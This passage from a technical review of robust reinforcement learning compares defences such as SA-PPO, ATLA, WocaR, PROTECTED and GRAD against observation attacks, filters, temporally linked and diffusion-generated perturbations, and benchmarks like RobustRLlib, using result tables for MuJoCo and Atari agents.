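| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −5.4 | −5.2 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 3,318 | 4,540 |

When the penalty lowered the return, the drop was usually less than 10%. The Atari results were similar. With the gradient search, SA-DQN matched ordinary DQN's score of 21 on Pong, and scored 33.9 against DQN's 34.0 on Freeway and 1,245 against DQN's 1,308 on BankHeist.

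Training directly on attacked observations reduced nominal returns far more. PPO agents attacked at half of their training steps had nominal returns of 174 on Hopper, −11 on Walker2d and 234 on Humanoid. DDPG agents attacked at every step fell to 973 on Hopper and 462 on Walker2d, and a DQN agent attacked on half its frames scored 10.1 on Pong.

Liu and colleagues compared the later defences, which use learned adversaries or worst-case estimates.

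| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA-SA | 3,291 | 3,842 | 6,157 | 5,359 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 4,178 | 6,289 | 5,469 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 | 4,156 | 6,032 | 5,596 |
| PROTECTED | 3,652 | 6,319 | 7,095 | 5,769 |

This comparison has no undefended agent, so the reward lost without perturbations has to be estimated from other experiments. Ordinary PPO scored 7,117 on HalfCheetah in the experiments that introduced ATLA. The first three defences scored 12% to 15% lower than that, and PROTECTED almost no lower. Compared with the PPO figures in the previous table, the same three scored 10% to 17% lower on Walker2d and 4% to 14% higher on Hopper. These are rough estimates, since the agents come from different training runs.

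### Why some defended agents do better

Longer training does not explain the gains from the smoothness penalty. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO for the same number of steps with and without it, 2 million on Hopper and Walker2d and 10 million on Humanoid. Tuning probably explains little of the gains. The defended agents reused the settings that an earlier search had found best for ordinary PPO, and the only additional setting was the penalty's weight, chosen from six values. Picking the best of six could produce a small gain by chance, but on Humanoid both versions of the penalty beat ordinary PPO by more than 1,100 points.

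The DDPG gains are less certain. Of each method's 11 agents, the table shows only the one with the median return under attack, and that agent's nominal return may be unusually high or low. On Walker2d, the ordinary agent's return also varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,418.

How weak the ordinary agent is predicts DDPG's gain from a robust objective better than the number of state components does. On Walker2d, ordinary DDPG earned a return of 1,870 and ordinary PPO 4,620. The robustness penalty raised DDPG's return to as much as 4,540, roughly what PPO achieved without it. On Hopper, where ordinary DDPG was already as good as PPO, the penalty lowered DDPG's return by 5% to 7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robust objective helps in tasks where the state has many components, such as Humanoid with 376, but DDPG gained more on Walker2d, with 17 components, than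 on Ant, with 111.

The penalty may therefore act as a regulariser that stabilises training that would otherwise go wrong. If so, another regulariser might raise the nominal return as much without making the agent robust, but the experiments did not include one. The action-robust agents of Tessler and colleagues also beat plain DDPG when there was no disturbance.

PROTECTED's lead on Walker2d, more than 2,000 points over every other defence, must come from its own policies rather than from choosing among several policies during deployment. When Liu and colleagues applied the same selection rule to the other three defences, the return without an attack was only 4,193.

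These policies trained for 7.5 million steps in total, compared with 5 million for ATLA. PROTECTED also used a network without memory on Walker2d, while ATLA-SA used an LSTM. Liu and colleagues suspect that the earlier defences often settle on a mediocre policy that small changes cannot improve. PROTECTED may avoid this because each new policy has to succeed where its predecessors fail. Training an ordinary PPO agent for 7.5 million steps would help to separate these explanations.

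### Filters that do more harm than the attack

Some defences leave the trained policy unchanged and filter its observations during use. Engineers can add such a filter to any agent, but it also alters observations that nobody has tampered with. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested filters on DQN, PPO and SAC agents in two tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving in traffic (Highway). They ran 600 episodes for each combination of agent, attack and filter, with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05.

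The table shows each agent's return, averaged over the budgets and divided by its return with no attack and no filter. A score of 1 means no loss, and a negative score means the average return fell below zero. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) is a one-step version of PGD.

| Agent and attack | No filter | Moving average | Coarser readings | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
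| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN, FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Outlier clipping limits readings that lie far from the recent median. The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it considered clean. On LunarLander, both did much more damage than the attacks. DQN's score with the detector was nearly the same under all three attacks tested, between −2.02 and −2.03, which suggests that the detector itself caused the failure. A descending spacecraft's height and speed change constantly, so the detector may mistake normal motion for an attack and leave the agent acting on old readings.

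The SAC agent on Highway is the clearest case, because the attacks had no effect on it. The detector alone reduced its return by more than 80%. The moving average, which Mohan and colleagues recommend as the most reliable filter on LunarLander, reduced its return by nearly half. Averaging the last three observations delays the agent's view of other cars, which may matter more in traffic than during a landing.

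Two of the other agents show why a score near or above 1 is not evidence of robustness. The PPO agent on Highway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every filter, so it may have been ignoring its observations. The PPO agent on LunarLander scored up to 1.47 under attack without a filter. It had learned the task poorly, and Mohan and colleagues attribute the gain to perturbations that happened to improve its policy.

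All these agents learned from unfiltered observations. Training them with the filter in place might remove much of the damage, since they could learn to allow for the delay.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

During training, an attack of fixed strength can be too weak in one state and too strong in another. An agent crossing an open field can recover from a very misleading observation that may be fatal on a narrow bridge. The agent should learn to avoid the bridge if there is another way across, but if there isn't, it can't learn anything from a strong attack there. To avoid this problem, FARR rules out whole conditions under which no policy can do well, while *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the strength of the attack in each state.

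The method requires that a policy adapted to the attack can still achieve

Q_attack(s,a) ≥ Q_worst(s,a) + α [ Q_nominal(s,a) − Q_worst(s,a) ],

where Q_nominal is the best value without an attack and Q_worst is the best value under the strongest allowed attack. At α = 1 the attack may not reduce the achievable value at all, and at α = 0 it can use its full strength. If an action is worth 10 without an attack and −20 under the strongest one, α = 0.6 requires that a value of at least −2 remain achievable.

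The choice of α affects which policy is best. The short route, along the ledge, is worth 8.5 in the nominal case and 4 in the worst case, so it is worth 4 + 4.5α under the strongest attack the rule permits. The long route, around the gorge, is worth 6. The agent therefore takes the long route if α is below about 0.44. Otherwise it takes the ledge and loses no nominal return.

If the strongest attack makes every action equally bad, the nominally optimal policy remains optimal for any α above 0. The agent can then learn to recover from disturbances on its usual route, but it gains nothing by choosing a safer one. To encourage safer routes, the designer has to limit the attack's strength so that some routes hold up better than others.

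For deep networks, a critic estimates the return of a slowly updated copy of the agent under attacks of different strengths. In each state, the algorithm tries 40 strengths and finds the largest one that keeps the estimated return above the limit. It then draws the attack strength at random, usually below that value. Occasional stronger attacks train the critic on the whole range. Because the limit depends on these estimates, the method does not guarantee that the task stays solvable.

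The main experiment took a SAC agent already trained on HalfCheetah and continued training it under observation attacks for 30 million steps. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 gave good returns over a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well only near that strength. Drawing the strength uniformly at random helped over a wider range, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 had a higher return without an attack and at every attack strength tested.

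These results come from three seeds on a single task. The strength limits used for the new method were those that gave the best results in preliminary runs, which may have favoured it. Uniform sampling is the most informative comparison because it also varies the attack strength, but independently of the state. The new method's lead over uniform sampling suggests that adjusting the attack to the state reduces the loss of nominal performance caused by adversarial training.

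## Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

The loss of nominal return is worth accepting only if the agent becomes more robust, and tests can easily overstate robustness. Since 2017, stronger attacks have exposed weaknesses in agents that had done well in earlier tests.

### Six generations of attack

The table lists the main kinds of attack on observations. All of them target a finished policy, and none changes the environment itself.

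| Attack | What the attacker needs | Limit on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step gradient (2017) | The policy network | ε at every step |
| Critic-based (2018–2020) | The policy network and an estimate of Q | ε at every step |
| Learned adversary (2021) | True states, actions and rewards | ε at every step |
| PA-AD (2021) | True states, actions, rewards and the policy network | ε at every step |
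| Linked over time (2023) | The same as PA-AD | ε at every step, and a smaller limit on the change between steps |
| Diffusion-generated (2025) | The policy, its Q-values, any defence in use, the true states and access to a clean environment | The image must look realistic |

The learned adversary and PA-AD both plan ahead, unlike gradient and critic-based attacks. PA-AD solves a simpler problem because it plans in the space of actions. Yanchao Sun and colleagues proved that a worst-case attack always exists that shifts the agent's action probabilities as far as the budget allows, so PA-AD only has to learn the direction of the shift.

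The comparison used undefended DQN agents, and PA-AD and the learned adversary trained for the same number of steps. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.0002 on Pong and 0.0005 on RoadRunner, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Pong | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 46,278 |
| Random noise | 21 | 44,725 |
| Lower the probability of the best action | −10 | 17,012 |
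| The same, with momentum | −14 | 15,823 |
| Critic-based | 14 | 5,765 |
| Learned adversary | 20 | 43,615 |
| PA-AD | −21 | 0 |

The learned adversary did little more harm than random noise. It had to choose a value for every pixel and did not learn to do so in the training it had. Testing with this adversary alone would have made an undefended agent look robust, although PA-AD reduced the same agent to the lowest possible score.

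These budgets are too small for a real attack through a camera. A change of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 256-level image, so the attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the software has rescaled them. The results are therefore better evidence of how sensitive the networks are than of how easily someone could attack them.

### The same defences under successive attacks

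The next table shows how the MuJoCo defences perform under three attacks. The figures for ordinary PPO and SA-PPO come from the PA-AD experiments, and the rest come from Liu and colleagues, who used the same budgets.

| Agent | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hopper* | | | |
| PPO | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| SA-PPO | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| ATLA-SA | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
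| PA-ATLA | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,277 | 2,390 | 2,579 |
| PROTECTED | 3,332 | 2,526 | 2,896 |
| *Walker2d* | | | |
| PPO | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| SA-PPO | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| ATLA-SA | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,093 | 3,770 | 2,722 |
| PROTECTED | 5,916 | 6,085 | 5,803 |
| *HalfCheetah* | | | |
| PPO | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| SA-PPO | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
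| ATLA-SA | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| WocaR-PPO | 5,319 | 5,365 | 4,269 |
| PROTECTED | 5,457 | 5,089 | 4,411 |
| *Ant* | | | |
| PPO | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA-SA | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,339 | 3,822 | 3,164 |
| PROTECTED | 4,683 | 4,524 | 4,312 |

We can measure a defence's gain by its lead over ordinary PPO under the same attack. When SA-PPO appeared, Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack available. On Walker2d, SA-PPO leads PPO by 2,472 points under Robust Sarsa but by only 238, about a tenth as much, under the later PA-AD attack. On Ant, it keeps 41% of its lead. On HalfCheetah, its lead hardly changes, and on Hopper it grows from 336 to 696 because PA-AD lowers ordinary PPO's score more than SA-PPO's.

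ATLA-SA was tested against the learned adversary. Under PA-AD, it keeps 94% of its lead over PPO on Hopper, 60% on Ant, 51% on HalfCheetah and 16% on Walker2d. On Ant, it still leads PPO by 2,800 points under PA-AD, but its return is only 220, compared with 5,359 without an attack.

PA-ATLA, WocaR-PPO and PROTECTED appeared with or after PA-AD, so this table does not test them against a newer attack. On Hopper, however, the older learned adversary lowers all three agents' returns more than PA-AD does. PA-ATLA, which trained against PA-AD, scores 1,289 points higher than ATLA-SA under that attack but 243 points lower under the learned adversary. If each agent is judged by its lowest return in the table, PA-ATLA's advantage over ATLA-SA on Hopper is 297 points.

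Liu and colleagues report the same average returns for ATLA-SA and PA-ATLA as those published with PA-AD in 2021. They describe a search over 108 trained adversaries, but they probably copied these figures instead of running the search on the two older defences. A new search might have lowered the two defences' returns further.

In the 2025 retest by Nakanishi and colleagues, WocaR did far worse on Ant and HalfCheetah than in this table but better on Walker2d, and PA-ATLA did worse on Hopper. Stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference, because the agents may have come from different training runs.

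The Atari defences also lost much of their advantage. Liang and colleagues tested them with perturbations of up to 3/255. On BankHeist, SA-DQN scored 1,176 under PGD, 1,024 under an attack on the probability of its best action, and 489 under PA-AD. Ordinary DQN scored 0 under PGD and 102 under PA-AD, so SA-DQN's lead fell from 1,176 to 387, about a third of its original size. RADIAL-DQN kept a similar share of its lead, and WocaR-DQN kept about half. PGD lowered ordinary DQN's score more than PA-AD did, so no single attack is the strongest against every agent.

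### Retraining against a known adversary

A defence may work only against the adversary it trained with. Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with an attacker that controls another player in the same game. The attacker misleads the agent only through that player's movements and cannot alter the agent's sensors or motors. One such adversary won 87% of its games, but only about 10% after the researchers retrained the agent against it. New adversaries trained against the retrained agent won as often as the original had at first. Testing the retrained agent against only the original adversary would therefore have overstated its robustness.

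Retraining does not always fail this completely, since three of the five agents that Lee and colleagues retrained also resisted new adversaries.

According to Liang and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Korkmaz found that adversarially trained agents may still be sensitive to new kinds of perturbation. Korkmaz later attacked agents with simple changes to the whole image, such as rotating or shifting it. Rotating an image by one degree leaves every object recognisable, but it can change the brightness of pixels along an edge by far more than the usual perturbation budget allows.

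### Perturbations linked over time

The standard budget lets an adversary push a sensor reading to one extreme at one step and to the other extreme at the next. Many real disturbances, such as wind, change more gradually. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit. If p_t is the perturbation at step t, the adversary must satisfy both

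‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to ε/5. If a distance sensor may be wrong by up to 1 metre, the error can change by at most 0.2 metres per step, so it takes at least ten steps to go from 1 metre too low to 1 metre too high. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the limit on change per step has no effect.

Under these linked attacks, the WocaR agent tended to fall to one side. A steady push can be harder to balance against than one that keeps changing direction. Every linked attack is also allowed under the standard budget, so the strongest standard attack must do at least as much damage as the strongest linked one. In the experiments, however, loosening the second limit on the adversary raised WocaR's return. The less restricted adversaries must therefore have missed harmful attacks available to them. Restricting the search made it easier to find a strong attack, so earlier tests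 with standard adversaries may have overestimated the return of robust agents.

### How GRAD trains its agents

The defence proposed in the same paper, GRAD (game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defence), keeps every policy that the agent and the adversary learn. It uses policy space response oracles (PSRO), a method for solving large games, and repeats four steps:

1. Play every agent policy against every adversary policy and record the average returns in a table.
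2. Find the equilibrium of the game in which each side may only choose among its recorded policies, possibly at random.
3. Train a new agent policy against the adversary's equilibrium mixture, and a new adversary policy against the agent's.
4. Add both to the collection.

Training stops when neither new policy does noticeably better than the existing mixtures.

In the game with two ledges, RARL's alternating updates can cycle forever. GRAD keeps both the left and the right policy for each side, so it finds the equilibrium in which each side chooses left or right with equal probability. Neither side can improve on that, so training stops.

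Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a limited length, the number of actions is finite, and each new policy is close to the best response. Every round before that point adds at least one new deterministic policy, and there are only finitely many, though the number can be enormous. With 2 actions and 20 possible observations, there are more than a million deterministic policies that react only to the current observation. The guarantee does not apply to the MuJoCo experiments, because their actions are continuous.

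For those experiments, they trained ten agents per setting and reported the one with median robustness, after training new adversaries against it. When linked attacks perturbed observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the best competing defence's. On Humanoid, GRAD led by 17% under standard attacks on actions and by 40% under linked ones. When linked attacks perturbed both observations and actions, GRAD led by at least 10% on every task and by 30% on several.

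The comparison included a version of PA-ATLA trained against linked attacks, so training against them does not explain GRAD's advantage. Longer training might explain part of it. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller tasks and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, whereas the ATLA agents trained for 2 million or 10 million steps, depending on the task. Comparing GRAD with a PA-ATLA agent trained for as many steps would show how much GRAD's collection of policies adds.

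### Realistic false images

An adversary that can change each pixel by only a few brightness levels can rarely change what an image shows. Xiaolin Sun and colleagues argue that existing defences do well partly because of this restriction. Their 2025 attack, SHIFT, has no limit per pixel and uses a diffusion model to generate plausible images that lead the agent to a worse action. A separate network, trained only on real images, steers the generated images towards realism.

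One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history and changes the current image, for example by removing a pedestrian from a self-driving car's view. The other, SHIFT-I, continues from the false images the agent has already received, so the car may appear to have passed a crossing that is still ahead. SHIFT-O's images stay closer to the true scene, but objects can vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I's images are more consistent over time but drift away from the true scene. No attack in the study changed the meaning of the scene while staying consistent with both the agent's earlier observations and the true state.

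The table gives returns, averaged over ten runs, with an attack at every step. Freeway is an Atari game in which the player crosses a busy road as often as possible. AirSim is a driving simulator. DMBP and DP-DQN are defences that use diffusion models to reconstruct the true state from recent observations.

| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
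| DQN | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Without an attack, DQN scored 34.1 on Freeway and 40.3 on AirSim. The two diffusion-based defences held up best against SHIFT-O. Against SHIFT-I, neither did clearly better than undefended DQN on AirSim, and DP-DQN did slightly worse than undefended DQN on Freeway. Both defences reconstruct the true state from recent observations, so a consistent false history probably misleads them. On Freeway, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN scored about 20 under both versions of SHIFT. They may have kept crossing regardless of what the screen showed, which still earns points in this game.

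No defence withstood the attacks on Pong, where every agent scored below −20 except DMBP, which scored −14 against SHIFT-O. On Doom, a shooting game, every agent's return was well below zero, compared with 75.4 for DQN without an attack. When SHIFT-O could attack at only a quarter of the steps, DMBP and DP-DQN scored about 65 on Doom, only about 10 points more than undefended DQN, which scored 55. The table has no unattacked returns for the defended agents, so the low AirSim scores of SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN may partly reflect poor driving even without an attack.

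The study also tested DP-DQN against other attacks in Freeway, where PGD and PA-AD each left it with 29.0 points at 15/255. Linking PA-AD's perturbations over time lowered the score only slightly, to 28.5. Korkmaz's rotation and shift reduced it to 27.2 and 26.8, while SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I reduced it to 21.8 and 10.6. SHIFT-O did more damage than rotation even though it changed the agent's action at fewer steps (23% compared with 27%), so the damage depends on which actions change as well as how many.

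An agent can score low against SHIFT even when no better policy exists. If a false image shows an empty crossing, an agent that relies on that image alone has no reason to brake. An agent with memory could notice that a pedestrian has vanished, but memory doesn't help if the false history is perfectly consistent. A fairer test would compare the agent's return with the best return possible without a camera. A second sensor that the attacker cannot alter may help more than further training. SHIFT also requires an attacker with extensive access, who can observe the true scene and replace the camera image in real time.

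### What a sound test requires

A sound test uses adaptive attacks, which target the specific defended policy and any filter, memory or selection rule it uses. PROTECTED, for example, can switch policies between episodes, so Liu and colleagues propose training its attacker against whichever policy in the set does best against that attacker. An attacker that also switches can be even harder to defend against. If someone swaps the gorge sensor's readings on half the days at random, the agent can't learn whether to trust them, and the best it can do is always take the ledge for 6.25.

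At least one adversary should be learned, with enough training to find a good attack. Liu and colleagues trained each adversary for 5 million steps, or 10 million on Ant, twice as many as PROTECTED's first policy received. Two checks can reveal a poor adversary. An adversary should do clearly more harm than random noise, unless the agent is robust, and a larger budget should never make it less harmful. The learned adversary on Pong fails the noise check, and the linked attacks on WocaR fail the budget check.

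The test should also cover several training runs, because luck can change which method ranks higher. Under PA-AD on Walker2d, 21 WocaR agents had a median score of 2,722, and the best scored 4,239. On Hopper, PROTECTED had a higher median than WocaR (2,896 vs. 2,579), but WocaR's best run scored higher (3,284 vs. 3,057).

Finally, evaluations should also include budgets larger than the one used in training, since a real disturbance may exceed it. SA-DQN held up well on RoadRunner at 1/255 but lost most of its score at 5/255. For each budget, papers should report the lowest return over all attacks, because an average can hide a failure. On Ant, SA-PPO's return averages 2,855 over random noise and four attacks, but PA-AD alone reduces it to −1,296.

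By these standards, the original results for SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO are weak evidence, because neither set of experiments included a learned adversary. ATLA-SA's tests covered many training runs and included learned adversaries, but only at the budget used in training. PROTECTED's tests were similar, but also included larger budgets, where they used only random noise. GRAD's tests used ten seeds and newly trained adversaries, but varied only the limit on changes between steps, not ε. WocaR's tests come closest to meeting all the requirements, with 20 seeds on MuJoCo, two kinds of learned adversary and results at several budgets. Yet WocaR's return on Ant fell below zero when another group tested it in 2025, so a method needs independent testing even when its designers have tested it thoroughly.

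## Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to others?

Most robust methods train against one kind of disturbance, but a real machine may have a worn motor, a drifting sensor and delayed commands at once. In the ledge example, preparing for one disturbance can help or hurt with another. An agent that prepares for ice takes the long route, which also protects it from takeovers that would throw it off the ledge. But suppose the long route includes a steep climb where a weak motor strands the agent 20% of the time, with a return of −20. The long route then has an expected return of only 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8, so preparing for ice has made the agent more vulnerable to a weak motor.

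### Why published tables cannot be compared

Comparing results across papers does not show how well robustness carries over, because the papers use different environments, perturbation budgets, training lengths and base algorithms. Gu and colleagues point out that researchers often test robust policies in one-off environments, which can be narrow or fitted too closely to the proposed method.

M2TD3 trains against the worst physical settings of the simulator. In tests by Foffano and colleagues, it did far worse than plain PPO on the unmodified Hopper after 1.5 million training steps. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) trained it for 5 million steps, and it had the best worst-case return on Hopper of the five methods compared.

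### Two earlier benchmarks

RRLS (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite) covers only changes in dynamics. It has six MuJoCo tasks, each with one, two or three physical settings to vary. In the hardest version of Hopper, for example, friction and torso mass both range from 0.1 to 3 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 4. Zouitine and colleagues tested the methods on the hardest versions of five tasks, with ten seeds each. All methods were based on TD3. The table gives average scores, scaled so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

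| Method | Worst setting | Average over settings |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Action-robust, noisy version | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 and domain randomisation each did best on the goal it trains for. In the worst case, RARL beat domain randomisation on Ant and HumanoidStandup but lost to it on the other three tasks, although the paper's text states the reverse.

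The action-robust agent had a lower worst-case mean than ordinary TD3 on all five tasks, so training against altered actions did not help with altered masses and friction. In Tessler and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the same kind of agent usually performed better than plain DDPG when mass changed. RRLS changes three settings at once and uses a stronger base algorithm, and either could explain the difference. Some scores are also very uncertain. On HumanoidStandup, for example, the spread of M2TD3's worst-case score is more than three times its lead over TD3.

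Robust Gymnasium (2025) covers more than perturbed dynamics and can combine several kinds of perturbation. When Gu and colleagues added random noise to the states or actions on HalfCheetah, standard agents got worse quickly, especially if the noise appeared only in testing. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when the robot's body changed shape.

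Two further tasks changed several features of the scene together, such as the distance to a door and the height of its handle. RSC, which is designed to ignore misleading correlations of this kind, was more robust on these tasks than ATLA, which trains against false observations. In another test, the adversary was a language model that chose false observations for a PPO agent on Ant, given a description of the task, the current state and the reward. These observations harmed the agent's performance more than uniform random noise did.

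Gu and colleagues ran different methods on different tasks, so their results do not give an overall ranking. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both benchmarks as new and not widely used.

### A common test for 20 algorithms

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, compares many more methods on the same tests. It contains 17 robust methods and six standard ones, and the main comparison covers 14 of the robust methods and all six standard ones. Some methods learn online, by interacting with the task, and others learn offline, from a fixed dataset. The tasks include walking robots, robot arms and hands, mazes, a racing car and a spacecraft landing.

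Chen and colleagues trained each method with five seeds, froze the resulting policies and ran each for 20 episodes per condition. To compare tasks, they converted the average return R into a normalised score:

100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

On Hopper, R_min is −20, the return of a random policy, and R_max is 3,234, the return of an expert. A return of 1,607 therefore scores 50.

The 220 perturbations fall into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body size or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the harshest by 0.6 or 1.4. Robust methods scored 10.3 points more than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the harshest. Both groups' scores fell as the perturbations grew.

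Most of the 220 perturbations behind these figures change the dynamics, through physical properties such as friction, gravity or wind. The rest alter actions in the mazes, and none changes the observations. The mildest level was also within the training range of one robust method, randomised SAC, which trained on multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1 for the walking robots.

The comparison with all standard methods also mixes the effect of robust training with the strength of the base algorithm. The next table separates the two, and its last two columns include only methods whose base algorithm was also tested.

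| Group | Lead over all standard methods | Lead over own base algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Online, changed environment | 9.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, changed data | 7.6 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Offline, generated trajectories | 9.8 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

The group that learns from generated trajectories has the largest lead over the standard methods, but about three-quarters of that lead comes from its base algorithm. The online methods gain more from robust training itself. However, part of the 5.5 points in the first row may come from longer training, because ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps and PPO for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it. Training a PPO agent for 5 million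 steps would show how much the longer training contributes.

### Which methods led under which disturbance

A separate test on Hopper perturbed one part of the loop at a time. The table shows which online method did best.

| Disturbance | Examples | Leader | Leader's intended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Motors at 80% strength, pushes of 60 newtons | Randomised SAC | Dynamics |
| Delays | Observations 2 to 16 ms late, actions 8 ms late | Randomised SAC | Dynamics |
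| Observations | Random noise, a gradient attack | ATLA-SA | Observations |
| Actions | Random noise, a force against the chosen action | ATLA-SA | Observations |

Each leading method also did best against a disturbance it was not designed for. A plausible reason for ATLA-SA's result is that training on false observations also trains the agent to recover from the wrong actions they cause. But ATLA-SA also has a memory of 100 steps and trained five times as long as the SAC-based methods, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

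The ranking comes from one task, and Chen and colleagues note that it depends on the task and the perturbations chosen. The best-performing offline methods also varied with the disturbance.

None of RobustRLlib's tests used a learned adversary. The attacks on actions followed fixed rules, such as opposing the agent's chosen action. The only attack on observations was MAD, which had done much less damage to SA-PPO on Hopper than Robust Sarsa did. The benchmark's version of MAD also requires a policy without memory, so it is unclear how hard the attack tested ATLA-SA. RobustRLlib therefore provides no evidence on whether the gains hold under stronger attacks.

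### Other evidence on carry-over

Training against one disturbance can make an agent more vulnerable to another. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), agents trained against small pixel perturbations were less robust than ordinary agents to natural changes in the image. In the 2025 tests with realistic false images, SA-DQN beat ordinary DQN on Freeway but not on AirSim.

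*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) found that agents coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or dynamics. Methods designed for robustness did about as well as other methods. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a 2022 cart-pole study, probably this one, in which training with observation noise lowered performance at every level of test noise. Training with a disturbance therefore does not guarantee robustness even to that disturbance.

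A method can also be robust to one change in dynamics but not another. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested DROCO, an offline method, under three kinds of change. DROCO's performance dropped by 42.1% under the mildest changes to the robot's body, but it stayed robust at all strengths of a perturbation chosen to lower the estimated value Q.

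Some training objectives seem to help against several kinds of disturbance. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) presents a method that favours predictable sequences of actions. Across six locomotion tasks, it did better overall than the methods it was compared with under changed mass, action noise and small observation noise. The paper attributes this to actions that vary less and so react less to disturbances. Actions and observations were tested with noise, which is usually much less damaging than an attack.

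### Several disturbances at once

An agent can pass separate tests for two disturbances and still fail when they occur together. Suppose ice and wind each raise the probability of falling off the ledge by 0.07. With either one alone, the probability is 0.12 and the ledge is worth 6.4, so the agent should still take it. With both, the probability is 0.19 and the ledge is worth 4.3, so the agent should go around it.

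Chen and colleagues tested combined disturbances on Hopper and on Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. They used ATLA-SA and RORL, which were the strongest online and offline methods. On Hopper, they changed friction, masses and motor strength, pushed the torso, added noise to the torques and delayed each action by one or two steps. On Pusher, they changed the physics and the timing of actions, added sensor noise and moved the goal by 25 cm.

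The combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance did, and both methods fell below half their nominal scores. Most of this drop comes from the individual disturbances rather than from combining them. On Hopper, delays alone lowered the score by about two-thirds, and changes in dynamics lowered it by even more. On Pusher, moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter, and changes in dynamics again lowered it the most.

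The Pusher test was also extreme, with ranges based on Peng and colleagues' robot-arm experiments but much wider. Link masses varied from 0.03 to 32 times the default, compared with 0.25 to 4 times in the original work, and joint damping reached 1,800 times the default, up from 20 times. A poor score on this test is weak evidence of how an arm would perform under ordinary wear.

Combining defences against different disturbances is a possible remedy, but it may not be easy. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* leaves combining its action-robust training with observation-robust methods to future work, noting that the two kinds of perturbation affect different parts of the model.

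### High reward and broken limits

An agent that keeps its return under a disturbance may still become unsafe. Safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost as well as a reward and requires the total cost to stay within a limit. The best policy often operates close to that limit. For instance, a car that should arrive quickly without speeding will drive just below the speed limit. If its speedometer reads slightly low, the car will speed and arrive sooner.

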